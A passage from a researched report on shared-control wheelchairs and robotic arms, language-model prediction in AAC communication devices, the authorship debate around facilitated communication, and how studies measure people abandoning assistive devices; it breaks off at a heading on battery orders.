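| Manual driving | The chair follows the joystick | The user misjudges the gap |
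| Warnings | The chair beeps or the joystick vibrates, but the user keeps full control | The user ignores the warning after many false alarms, or reacts too late |
| Stopping before a collision | The chair slows, stops, and lets the user steer away | The chair stops at a gap it could have passed through |
| Blended steering | The chair combines the joystick command with its own | The chair steers towards a place the user did not choose |
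| Full autonomy | The user names a destination and the chair drives there | The user stops watching, or cannot easily change the destination |

Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, tested a stopping mode that slowed the chair within 60 cm of an obstacle and halted it at 30 cm. That rule alone would have made it impossible to park at a table, so the chair could creep closer during parking tasks.

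Some robotic arms alternate control with the user instead of blending it. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one such system. The user steers the arm towards an object with a joystick. When the camera on the arm's wrist finds a printed tag on the object, a circle appears on a touchscreen, and tapping it makes the arm carry out the precise part of the movement. The user decides when the arm moves on its own but has little influence on how it moves.

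### A doorway example

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes linear blending as the typical way to combine the two sets of commands:

final command = (1 − *a*) × user command + *a* × machine command

When *a* is 0, the user drives manually, and when *a* is 1, the machine drives alone.

Suppose a wheelchair is 72 cm wide, like the one in the navigation study *ChairNav* (2026). It is two metres from a doorway 90 cm wide and lined up with the centre, so it has 9 cm to spare on each side. The user pushes the joystick straight ahead at 0.5 m/s and will reach the door in four seconds. The machine wrongly estimates that the user wants the desk to the right of the door, so it commands the same forward speed plus 0.2 m/s to the right.

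| *a* | Drift to the right at the door | Result | Leftward command needed to cancel the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | Passes through | None |
| 0.1 | 8 cm | Passes with 1 cm to spare | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.5 | 40 cm | Hits the frame | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.8 | 64 cm | Hits the frame | 0.8 m/s |

To go straight, the user has to steer left at *a* / (1 − *a*) times the machine's sideways speed. When *a* is 0.5, the user can do this if they notice early enough. When *a* is 0.8, a joystick with a top speed of 0.5 m/s can't command the speed needed, so the user can only stop.

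The same formula helps when the user makes the error. If a weak hand lets the chair drift right at 0.04 m/s, it will be 16 cm off course at the door and hit the frame. If the machine correctly commands straight ahead and *a* is 0.5, the drift is only 8 cm and the chair gets through. The best value of *a* therefore depends on whose errors are larger. Blending can also cause a collision when both plans are good. If the user steers left around a pillar and the machine steers right, an equal mix drives the chair into the pillar.

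Many systems raise *a* as the machine becomes more confident in its estimate of the goal, which makes confident mistakes the hardest to correct. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robotic arm that gives the user more authority when its confidence is low, and otherwise moves in a way that shows which object it is heading for. In user studies, people understood the arm's estimate better and needed less effort to control it. A wheelchair that turned clearly towards the desk at once would also be easier to correct than one that drifted gradually into the door frame.

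### Do users prefer control to performance?

In the often-cited *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robotic arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group commanded each movement. The other clicked on an object in a camera view, and the arm fetched it. The automatic mode took significantly less effort and about the same time, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

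*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues on the same study, gives scores for the device's effect on the user's life on a scale from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. With so few people, chance could easily explain the gap, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each person also used only one mode, so nobody compared the two. The study shows that saving effort did not make people more satisfied, but it does not establish that they preferred control.

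In the automatic group, needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.90), while in the manual group the correlation was weak (−0.30). People seemed to forgive poor performance more readily when they were in control than when the machine was. The manual group also got faster with practice, so results from a single session could understate the benefits of manual control.

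Kane Styler and colleagues had twelve power wheelchair users get a drink and make popcorn with a robotic arm, using both a joystick alone and shared control. Participants opened a cabinet in 39% of attempts with the joystick alone and in more than 90% with shared control. With shared control, median workload fell from 40.4 to 22.5 out of 100 for the drink and from 50.4 to 24.6 for the popcorn. Yet only six people preferred shared control, while five preferred the joystick and one liked both equally.

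People who chose the joystick valued control and flexibility, and some enjoyed trying to beat the automatic system. Others chose shared control to save effort, especially when tired. Everyone used shared control first, and this practice with the tasks may have made the joystick more appealing. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, some people similarly wanted automatic movement as a backup for days when they were ill or got stuck.

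One possible solution is to let people set *a* themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted a robotic arm's assistance, and all of them settled on a setting. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports that the settings people chose did not give the best performance, even after they had tried the one that did.

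Collier and colleagues gave 24 people from the general public a dial to set *a*. In an earlier part of the study, higher values had produced shorter, more direct movements but made people feel less in control. With the dial, the average setting was near 0.5 in 54% of 192 attempts, near 1 in 20% and at 0 in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and participants didn't move it during two-thirds of attempts. A manufacturer's default setting may therefore determine how much control most users have.

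Other groups liked automation more. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults directed simulated kitchen robots using eye movements and brain signals recorded from the scalp. Participants generally preferred full automation, and rated the most manual mode worst even for their sense of control. Giving every command does not guarantee control when the machine often misreads commands, and the brain signals were noisy. In the most manual mode, users had to repeat their commands after every failed attempt, whereas the fully automatic robot retried by itself.

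In *CoNav Chair* (2025), 21 people without impairments used a wheelchair under manual, shared and autonomous control. Routes and travel times were similar under shared and autonomous control, and people's earlier experience with joysticks seemed to influence which mode they preferred. Experienced wheelchair users may therefore judge a new steering system differently from the volunteers without impairments who often test such systems.

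### Older adults who could not drive safely alone

Viswanathan and colleagues worked with ten people aged 62 to 98 who lived in Canadian care homes and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Manual driving was often not an option for them. Over five sessions, each participant completed 45 short drives, such as entering an elevator or parking at a table. They used the stopping mode as well as one that steered away from obstacles and one that was fully automatic. A researcher standing out of the way operated the "intelligent" functions with a second joystick. The researchers told participants about this before each session, but some still seemed to believe that the chair was acting by itself.

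| Comparison, over 50 rankings | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or stopping | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Steering correction or automatic | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Automatic or stopping | 52% | 36% | 12% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. Participants therefore tended to prefer help that let them keep driving to a chair that only stopped or one that took over. One woman wanted the chair to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody.

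Some participants still supported the automatic mode. It did best on the hallway drive, a long, routine task. A man with Parkinson's disease would use it to reach the dining room when his symptoms left him no alternative, but wanted to drive himself at other times. Another participant would have used it all day. Preferences varied with the person's condition and the task, so a single permanent setting would suit few participants.

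These rankings may be too favorable to the automatic mode, because a skilled human drove it almost perfectly. People might like a real system less if they tolerate a machine's mistakes as poorly as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have tested much of this technology in laboratories or similar settings, where failures have minor consequences.

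### Relying on a chair that breaks down

There is far more evidence on how ordinary wheelchairs fail in daily life. SCIRE Project's *Table 13. Falls Accidents Repair and Maintenance Issues with Adverse Effects* (2024) summarises McClure's 2009 study of 2,213 Americans with spinal cord injuries who used a wheelchair more than 40 hours a week. About 45% had needed a repair in the previous six months. Breakdowns had stranded 140 people, injured 42, and caused 47 to miss a medical appointment and 33 to miss work or school.

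Newswise's *Medicare Reimbursement Chances May Contribute to Increased Rates of Breakdowns and Consequences* (2012) reports on a study of more than 700 wheelchair users by Worobey, Boninger and colleagues. In 2006–2011, 53% needed a repair within six months, up from 45% in 2004–2006. The rate of harmful consequences rose from 22% to 30.5%. The researchers suspected that changes in insurance payments had lowered wheelchair quality.

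Toro, Worobey and colleagues then surveyed 591 users. Of the 377 (64%) who had needed a repair, 69 had been stranded. SCI BC's *Breakdown Blues* describes a later survey of 533 users, in which 56% had needed a repair and about 42% of those suffered consequences. According to Harvard Health's *Millions rely on wheelchairs for mobility, but repair delays are hurting users*, the consequences lasted a median of five days. Among the people affected, 27% could not leave home and 12% could not leave bed.

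Repairs can be slow. *Wheelchair Repairs* (Worobey, Canter and colleagues, 2025) found a median wait of 14 days among 301 people who had needed at least one. For 14% of them, no repair had been completed. In an interview with Shirley Ryan AbilityLab (2026), a US rehabilitation hospital, a wheelchair user called Lee described fitting hardware-store bolts while waiting, despite knowing that the wrong bolts would wear out the chair faster. Lee also had to work from home when the chair was not fit to travel.

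Relying on an unreliable chair can be the calibrated choice when the alternative is not moving at all, so Lee's reliance is not overtrust. If a chair breaks down on one day in 100, a user who stays in bed to avoid being stranded gives up 99 days of mobility. A working backup chair would help more than a warning to be careful.

Continued use is therefore poor evidence that a device works well. The first three surveys included only people who used their chairs for about 40 hours a week or more, so they missed anyone who had largely stopped using one. People with other ways to get around may behave differently. In a 1993 survey by Phillips and Zhao, people abandoned mobility aids more often than other devices.

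Toro and colleagues found that power chairs most often needed repairs to their electrical, power and control systems, and an intelligent chair adds sensors and software to these. The surveys don't show how often AI steering would fail, but they suggest that failure is a problem to plan for. If the steering assistance fails, a user who can drive safely without it can switch to manual control, but one who can't loses the use of the chair.

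### Accidents and misuse

Steering assistance can make a chair more dangerous if the driver relies on it too much. *An intelligent powered wheelchair to enable mobility of cognitively impaired older adults* describes an early prototype that stopped the chair in 95% of trials with an obstacle. Suppose an attentive driver without the system would hit 20 of every 1,000 obstacles approached. If the system prevents 95% of those collisions, the driver hits only one. But a driver who pays no attention and leaves all the stopping to the system hits 50, more than the attentive driver would hit without it.

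Some of Viswanathan's participants noticed this risk. One worried that her mind would wander in automatic mode. Another often fell asleep in it and feared forgetting how to drive. A third tried to run into things to find out whether the chair would stop. This is a sensible check at low speed, but a few successful stops cannot show whether a system is 95% reliable or much safer.

Falls are common even without automation. SCIRE Project summarises a study by Nelson in which 204 of 659 wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries reported 553 falls, one of them fatal. People whose home entrance was hard to use were more likely to be injured in a fall.

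Many people also use wheelchairs in conditions they were not built for. In *Perspectives of basic wheelchair users on improving their access to wheelchair services*, a Kenyan woman said thorns kept puncturing her tyres. She had no spare parts or local repairer, so others kept pushing her in the chair until the damage spread to the wheel. In *Policy implementation in wheelchair service delivery in a rural South African setting*, users said the only official repair centre was 800 km away, and one said a repair could take up to a year.

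Such use is misuse only if the person had a better choice. The woman in Kenya could use only a damaged chair or no chair at all. Parasuraman and Riley use the term *abuse* for automation introduced without regard to its effects on people, which describes her case better, although her chair was not automated. Whoever supplied the chair had not made sure it suited the terrain or arranged for repairs. An intelligent chair tested only in smooth, well-lit corridors could cause the same problem.

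### Refusing people a powered chair

The opposite worry is that safety rules keep people from moving at all. Care staff had already refused powered wheelchairs to five of Viswanathan's ten participants, in effect imposing disuse on them. Viswanathan, Little and colleagues point out in *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* that such refusals reduce people's mobility and make them more dependent on caregivers.

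Refusal can still be justified, because a powered chair can injure frail people nearby who have not agreed to the risk. One of Viswanathan's participants, whom staff had rejected as a driver, said that the stopping mode "protects people from me in the chair". Some people are themselves afraid of the chair. In *Wheelchair as a nexus*, a stroke survivor in China worried about losing control of an electric wheelchair, but disliked always needing a caregiver's help with a manual one.

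Driving assistance could change who qualifies for a powered wheelchair. Viswanathan and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Zeng and colleagues of a chair that gently pulled its driver towards a chosen path. The five participants had cerebral palsy or brain injuries. None could drive a wheelchair independently beforehand, but all five could operate the powered chair with the system. French developers have tested a collision-avoidance add-on, partly so that more people could qualify. Their own account, INSA Rennes' *Smart power wheelchair*, reports that trial results support the add-on's use by people who have difficulty driving.

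An assessor who tests only manual driving would still reject all these people. A fairer assessment would also test them with the assistance they would use, in the places where they would drive, and compare the remaining risk with the effects of refusing them a chair. A low speed limit would reduce that risk but make trips slower. At the 0.3 m/s that Viswanathan and colleagues set for safety, a 50-metre corridor takes nearly three minutes, compared with 36 seconds at 5 km/h. One participant complained that the drive into an elevator or parking space "takes hours".

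## Making sure a communication device says what its user means

A wheelchair driver can usually see when the chair has misinterpreted their intention and is going to the wrong place, but a communication device that makes the same mistake speaks the wrong words aloud, and listeners take them for the user's own. Users who can read can check the words first, but augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is so slow that they are under constant pressure to skip the check or accept words that are only close to what they mean.

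### From symbol boards to eye-typing

The simplest forms of AAC need no electronics. A person may answer yes or no with a gesture, or point to symbols in a book. Someone who can move only their eyes can use an E-tran board, a transparent sheet printed with letters. A caregiver holds it up and works out which letter the user is looking at. *Blink-To-Live eye-based communication system for users with speech impairments* gives the board's price as $260, compared with $5,000 to $10,000 for a commercial eye-tracking device.

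In the lecture *Telling tales*, Annalu Waller (2018), an AAC researcher who has cerebral palsy, describes how people use electronic communication devices. People who cannot spell pick pictures that stand for stored words and phrases. Some devices spread the pictures over many pages, while others give each word a code of up to three icons, which is quick to use but takes great effort to learn. People who can spell may type with a finger or by resting their gaze on each key while a camera tracks their eyes. Someone with only one reliable movement can use switch scanning. The device highlights one row after another until the user presses a switch, then highlights the items in that row one at a time until the user presses it again.

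Waller's figures show how long a seven-word request takes.

| Method | Words per minute | Time for "I would like a glass of water" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch scanning | 2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Selecting keys directly | 8–10 | 42–53 seconds |
| With word prediction or abbreviations | 12–18 | 23–35 seconds |
| Natural speech | 125–185 | 2–3 seconds |

A pause of more than three seconds in a conversation is awkward, and even the fastest of these AAC users will usually take longer than that to reply. Designers have therefore tried for decades to predict what the user is about to type.

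### Keystroke saving and near misses

The usual measure of how much work a prediction saves is

keystroke saving = 1 − keystrokes / characters

"I would like a glass of water" has 29 characters, including spaces. If the user types the seven initials, "iwlagow", and picks the full sentence from a list, that takes eight keystrokes, counting the selection, instead of 29, a saving of 72%.

The same initials also fit "I would love a glass of wine" and "I was looking at Grandma's old watch". *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) notes that language models often misread ambiguous input when they have little context. At dinner, a transcript of the conversation might rule out the sentence about the watch, but not the one about wine.

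If the list offers wine but not water, the user has to decide whether to correct the word. In SpeakFaster, a system described below, accepting a sentence takes one action, while replacing a word takes four: selecting the sentence, selecting the wrong word, choosing another and pressing the speak button. The correction raises the total from eight actions to 11 and reduces the saving to 62%. At about four seconds an action, it adds at least 12 seconds to an already awkward silence.

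If a communication device suggests "I would love a glass of water" to a user who wants water, accepting it is sensible. Accepting a suggestion that asks for wine instead would be a worse choice, especially if the user takes medicine that does not mix with alcohol. Both suggestions save 72% of keystrokes, so that figure means little without a measure of accuracy.

### How much language models speed up typing

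*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a system from a team mostly at Google. As the user types the initials of the words in a sentence, a language model offers five full sentences that fit both the initials and the conversation so far. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word to narrow the choice. If only one word is wrong, the user can ask for other words with the same initial.

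In a simulation, a perfect user saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% using ordinary word prediction. Initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of the sentences. Without the earlier conversation, that share fell by about half.

Cai and colleagues then tested SpeakFaster on 19 people who did not use AAC and typed by hand. With SpeakFaster, participants typed about 13% faster than usual when copying scripted dialogues but about 10% slower when composing their own replies. Their word error rates in the scripted dialogues did not differ significantly between SpeakFaster and the ordinary keyboard. People typing with one finger got 2.5% of words wrong with SpeakFaster and 1.6% with the ordinary keyboard, while those free to type as they liked got 2.9% and 4.0% wrong.

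The system helped two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, much more. Both were experienced eye-typists.

| Participant and task | Usual keyboard (words per minute) | SpeakFaster (words per minute) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participant, scripted | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Laboratory participant, own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
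| Field participant, own phrases | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

The 46% increase could be due to chance. Part of the 29% difference may come from the setting, because the field participant's usual speed was measured in six months of daily conversation and his SpeakFaster speed in 27 phrases he typed to an experimenter.

Checking the suggestions took up much of the time that the laboratory participant saved on typing. He needed about 13 seconds to choose a sentence in the scripted dialogues and 21 seconds when composing his own, compared with 4 or 5 seconds for a key press. When he asked for a replacement word, he found the one he wanted 58% of the time in scripted dialogues but 21% in his own. The model evidently predicted his own vocabulary less well.

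Researchers can calculate a word error rate when users type from a script because they know what the text should be, but in free conversation only the user knows what they meant to say. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests recording when people accept a "close-enough" prediction and when they feel they have to edit it. Users could also review their logs and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they had. They would need to do this soon after the conversation, before they forgot what they had planned to say.

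### Authenticity, humour and control

Concern about authorship is older than language models. Waller recalls that in the 1990s therapists and teachers objected that word prediction was putting words into children's mouths. Language models can now supply whole sentences, and AAC users have mixed feelings about them.

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, asked 12 AAC users to try a prototype that turned short inputs into full replies or requests. Most found the suggestions very or extremely useful, although sometimes none of the four offered conveyed what they meant. They liked saving effort but wanted phrases in their own style. The University of Maryland, where Valencia works, also reports that they did not want to lose their personal expression.

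Humour sharpens this conflict because a joke has to be both personal and quick. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AAC users and had five of them test four joke-writing interfaces in staged conversations. One interface wrote a joke from the conversation without any input from the user. The others let users select keywords or parts of the transcript.

The researchers conclude that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical. Only four people tried the automatic interface, and although none rated it unhelpful, their behaviour gives the conclusion limited support. One typed all his own comments, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. Another asked for new suggestions at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise wrote their own jokes. A third let the AI answer a question about whether she liked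 pineapple on pizza, and said of the suggestions, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." Letting an AI supply an opinion about pizza has no consequences in a staged conversation, so people may guard their opinions more carefully elsewhere.

Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, uses AAC full-time. He later collected 19,764 of his own messages and trained a model on them, after filtering out 269 with language he did not want it to repeat. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes his three months of using the model. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and most often took a single word. He averaged 41.7 words per minute with accepted suggestions and 31.4 without, but speeds varied widely, and he may have accepted suggestions mainly in messages that were easy to predict.

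His rejections show where the model failed. While he was helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. When he was rushing at an airport, he rejected all 130. The model also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work. The information was accurate, but he didn't want to mention it.

The suggestions the user accepted are harder to interpret. When he was describing a study, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", and he accepted this although he had not meant to say it. The addition was correct and he endorsed it, so it was his statement in the sense that matters to most listeners. But over the three months he noticed that the model's suggestions steered conversations towards familiar topics and phrases, and approving one sentence at a time would not prevent this.

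Weinberg shows people his screen as he types, so they sometimes attributed suggestions to him before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Someone who types 31 words a minute can reject a bad suggestion with little effort, but someone who types two words a minute would be much more tempted to accept it.

*What I Think about When I Type about Talking* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) describes another approach, a prototype called GenieTalk that predicts only sentences the user has typed before. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", the user can take the first five words and type a new ending. Waller, who helped develop GenieTalk and has used it intermittently since 2019, felt for the first time that she was communicating in her own voice. Her experience suggests that this approach can preserve a user's style, but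 a sentence in the user's own words can still be wrong for the occasion, as Weinberg's was.

### Why people give up AAC devices

Many people stop using their devices before these questions arise. Waller lists four common reasons why people abandon devices or never adopt them: poor usability, high learning demands, a lack of professional expertise and difficulty physically operating the device. She also describes research by Judge and Townend, who surveyed 43 AAC users and 68 professionals and interviewed 18 users. Their participants also mentioned breakdowns, unsuitable voices, slow communication and having no say in choosing the device.

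Users need partners to set up the device, add vocabulary and give them time to reply. Waller notes that family, teachers and care staff often have little or no training in this. Most of this evidence predates language models, which may speed up communication without helping an untrained carer.

AAC users tend to rely on yes/no signals and paper boards even when they have an electronic device, and this can be a sound choice. A person using switch scanning needs three and a half minutes to ask for a glass of water. With a partner who knows them, they might point to a picture of a drink and nod at "Water?" within seconds. A paper board also needs no battery or internet connection. Weinberg had to switch his suggestions off on a camping trip with no signal.

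Waller and colleagues argue that refusing to learn a new system is also rational when the benefit is uncertain. The laboratory participant with ALS practised SpeakFaster for 4.1 hours. At his scripted speeds, it then saved him about 5.6 seconds a word, so he would recover the practice time after about 2,600 words. That makes the practice worthwhile for someone who writes a few hundred words a day, but the participant could not have known the gain in advance, and another user might gain nothing. An update could also change the system before the user had recovered the practice time.

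Low-tech methods also produce errors. A partner can misread a gaze or guess the end of a sentence too soon, and Waller and colleagues observe that people who choose a skilled human partner accept some misinterpretation. These methods also limit users to what the partner thinks to ask, and they require the partner to be there. A device is still worth having for a private phone call or a conversation with a stranger, even if its owner leaves it off at home.

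### Facilitated communication

A human helper can also end up writing the message. In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator physically supports a person with little or no speech, often autistic, who is pointing to letters. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* describes support at the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder, which the facilitator was originally meant to withdraw as the person became more skilled. In related methods, the helper holds up a letterboard without touching the person.

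An observer cannot tell whether the facilitator or the other person is choosing the letters, and the facilitator may guide the other person without realising it. Supporters still believe the technique reveals literacy that nobody had noticed.

The Transmitter describes a simple test in which the disabled person sees a picture that the facilitator cannot. In a stricter version, the two see different pictures. If the disabled person sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, the message "key" must have come from the disabled person, and "cup" from the facilitator.

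Facilitated communication failed such tests in the 1990s. *Facilitated communication and authorship*, a systematic review of the controlled experiments, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" and concluded that the technique has no validity. *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence* (Hemsley and Bryant, 2018) found no later studies showing that disabled people wrote the messages. It also cites warnings from at least 19 professional bodies. A literature review in Right to Know's *FOI 23/24*, an Australian freedom-of-information release, cites a 1994 professional resolution on the technique.

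This makes facilitated communication the clearest documented case of misuse in AAC. People relied too heavily on messages that the method could not dependably convey, although the unreliable part was a human helper rather than a machine. People who believe the messages may also stop looking for a method that the disabled person can control.

Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) defend facilitated communication in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*. They accept that most controlled studies failed to confirm that users wrote their own messages, but point out that some did confirm it, and they offer movement measurements from a single case as further evidence. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* uses eye movements to support a similar claim about people who point to letters with an assistant's help, and argues that the assistant helps with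 difficulties of movement and attention. These measurements can show that a person looked at a letter and moved towards it, but they are weaker evidence that the person chose the letter, because someone following a helper's cues would also look and move.

*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* makes a claim about writing style, but differences in style do not show who decided what to say, because a facilitator might write differently for each person they help.

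Anxiety or trouble naming pictures could explain why a user who writes their own messages gives blank or wrong answers on a picture test, but not why the messages name a picture only the facilitator saw. The user also doesn't need a perfect score. Someone guessing among ten equally likely pictures each time would get at least five out of ten right less than 0.2% of the time.

There is less evidence about held letterboards. *Systematic Reviews*, a list on a site critical of facilitated communication, summarises a review of one such method, the Rapid Prompting Method, that found no studies meeting its inclusion criteria. By that standard the method is untested, so the review does not show that it fails. Ralf Schlosser, an AAC researcher at Northeastern University, told The Transmitter that advocates must prove authorship. The Star's *The assisted spelling technique* (2026) reports that assisted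 spelling is inspiring hope while scientists remain unconvinced.

### An authorship test for AI-drafted speech

A comparable test for an AI system would give the user information that the model lacks. A researcher could turn off the device's camera, privately show the user a picture of a glass of water, and ask them to request what it shows. To mirror the test with different pictures, the researcher would give the model a misleading transcript, such as a conversation about wine. The researcher would then check whether the message the user finally speaks matches the picture.

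The test should score the sentences the user speaks rather than the model's drafts. Suppose the model offers only wrong sentences in 30 of 100 trials, and the user corrects the mistake in 24 of those trials but speaks a wrong sentence in the other six. The overall error rate is 6%, but the user let a mistake through in 20% of the trials where the model offered no correct sentence. The 20% better measures the user's control, because a more accurate model would lower the overall error rate even if the user became no better at stopping mistakes. Researchers should also count the correct drafts that users reject.

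The test needs to resemble real conversation, with a partner waiting for an answer. Frisch and colleagues suggest that people may accept longer predictions as they tire, so testing only the first ten minutes could give too favourable a result. The test should also include names and other unpredictable words, because a model can get predictable words like "water" right by guessing.

Opinions need a different test because no picture shows the right answer. Weinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants changed what people wrote and what they later believed. Researchers could randomly give half the users suggestions in favour of pineapple on pizza and half suggestions against it. If the two groups then expressed different opinions on average, that would show the suggestions had influenced them, even if every user had read and approved every word.

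The comparison with facilitated communication does not fit many AAC users, because they can read a draft, reject it and type something else without help. Weinberg did so thousands of times. These users have already shown that they can write their own messages, so a poor test result would be a reason to change the device or its settings rather than to doubt the person. It would be unfair to make AAC users pass a test before anyone believed them.

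The case for AI-drafted sentences is weaker when the user cannot check them. Waller cites an estimate that up to 90% of people with complex communication needs since birth struggle to acquire functional literacy. If a model expands two symbols into a fluent sentence, some of these users will be unable to read what it added. A device could play the draft through an earphone and wait for approval, but this helps only if the user understands the sentence and can reliably refuse it. Otherwise, the device could speak only the words for the two chosen symbols. This would be slower and less fluent, but listeners would know which words came from the user.

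## Measuring how many people stop using a device

The many reasons AAC users give for abandoning a device don't show how many people stop using one. Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers differ on who counts as having started, what counts as use, when to check, and how to handle people they cannot trace.

### Who started, what counts as use, and when

People who never started using a device have not stopped using it, and including them in the total lowers the share who kept using it. In *Who Wants to Self-Track Anyway?* (2016), a study of a phone app, 242 of the 796 people who installed the app never opened it. If 100 people had still been using it at the end, that would have been 13% of those who installed it but 18% of those who ever opened it.

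Naylor, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Pre-Fitting Factors and 2-Year Hearing Aid Use Persistence*, make a similar distinction between uptake and persistence in hearing aid use. Uptake means accepting the offer of an aid and having it fitted, and persistence means still using it at a stated time afterwards. Most earlier research mixed the two, so its rates combine people who gave up an aid with people who never had one.

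The definition of use matters just as much. *Compliance With the Use of Low-Vision Aids in a Greek Population* reports that 74 of 75 people (99%) still used their aids after a year, but 11 used them only rarely and 17 only sometimes. The rate would have been 84% if the study had counted only people who used their aids at least sometimes, and 61% if it had counted only frequent users. A hearing aid trial, *Evaluation of the I-PLAN Intervention to Promote Hearing Aid Use*, counted people as regular users if they wore their aids for more than four hours a day. Of the 211 who came to the follow-up appointment, 73% did. The rest had not necessarily stopped using their aids, since someone might want one only for dinner with the family.

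Researchers also have to decide when to check whether people still use a device and how long a break to allow. Checking early misses people who stop later, and allowing only a short break counts temporary interruptions as abandonment. *Exploring the Potential for Smartphone-Based Reflection to Support Socioemotional Competence Development*, a study of an app for student nurses, counted anyone inactive for more than two weeks as having stopped. Under that rule, a hearing aid wearer who spent three weeks in hospital without the aid would be counted as having abandoned it.

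### People who cannot be traced

People who miss a follow-up appointment may be the most likely to have stopped using their device. Iwahashi, Jardim and Bento (2015), in *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service*, selected 376 people in Brazil who had received their first hearing aids a year earlier. Only 200 attended the appointment, and 26 of them were not using a hearing aid. The reported rate of non-use was therefore 13%, but the rate among all 376 is unknown because 176 did not attend.

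| Assumption about the 176 | Total not using an aid | Share of all 376 |
|---|---|---|
| None had stopped | 26 | 7% |
| They stopped as often as attenders | 49 | 13% |
| Half had stopped | 114 | 30% |
| All had stopped | 202 | 54% |

Neither extreme is likely. Some of the missing people had returned their aids and had certainly stopped. Others were ill, had trouble travelling or did not answer the phone, and could still have been wearing theirs. Some had died, and they should not count as either users or people who stopped. Iwahashi and colleagues don't say how many were in each group, but if 20 had died, the possible range would still be 7% to 51%.

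Tracing even a few of the missing people would help much more than surveying more attenders. Suppose the researchers had visited 30 of the 176, chosen at random, and found that 12 had stopped. The best estimate for the whole group would then be 26%, with a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way.

### What each method misses

| Method | How it can miss someone who has stopped | How it can miss someone who continues |
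|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person wants to please the clinic | The person forgets occasional use |
| Usage logs | The owner leaves the device switched on in a drawer | The device never sends its data |
| Battery orders | The person stops soon after ordering | The person buys batteries elsewhere or uses few |
| App retention | The person opens the app by accident | The person rarely needs the app |

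Hearing aid researchers have mostly relied on self-report. *A Systematic Review of Studies Measuring and Reporting Hearing Aid Usage*, which covered research since 1999, found 32 studies that used standard questionnaires, 21 that used their own, and only one that used battery consumption. Even standard questionnaires can give different results for the same person. One asks how many hours a day people wear their aids, and another asks what share of a particular activity they wear them for. Someone who wears aids only to watch two hours of television each evening would look like a light user on the first and, for television, a full-time user on the second.

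Self-report also depends on people being willing to give an unflattering answer. Many of the Brazilian participants were grateful for their free aids and, according to the researchers, overstated their satisfaction on a questionnaire. Gratitude could inflate reports of use too. Some participants wore aids with flat batteries, so a truthful answer about wearing the aid would not show that it was working.

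Usage logs don't rely on memory, but studies that use them can still miss people who have stopped using a device. *Clustering Users Based on Hearing Aid Use* analysed 453,612 days of data from 15,905 people and found average use of 10 hours a day. Everyone had used a phone app's tracking feature, and the analysis left out days with less than an hour of use. Under that rule, a person who wore an aid for 10 hours a day for 10 days and then not at all for 20 would still average 10 hours a day, although the true average over the 30 days would be 3.3. *Real-World Hearing Aid Usage Patterns and Smartphone Connectivity* checked how well data sent through a phone matched the aid's own records, but it too covered only people who had signed up for tracking.

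Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, suggest asking people about their devices as they go about their day. Their phone app for users of wheelchairs, walkers and artificial limbs sends a short questionnaire at seven unpredictable times a day. A second app lets users report a problem when it happens. Together, the apps could show how a series of small problems leads someone to stop using a device, which a survey a year later might miss. But in pilot tests, power-saving settings on some phones blocked or delayed the questionnaires, so the phone may be the reason an answer is missing.

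### Battery orders from 284,175 veterans

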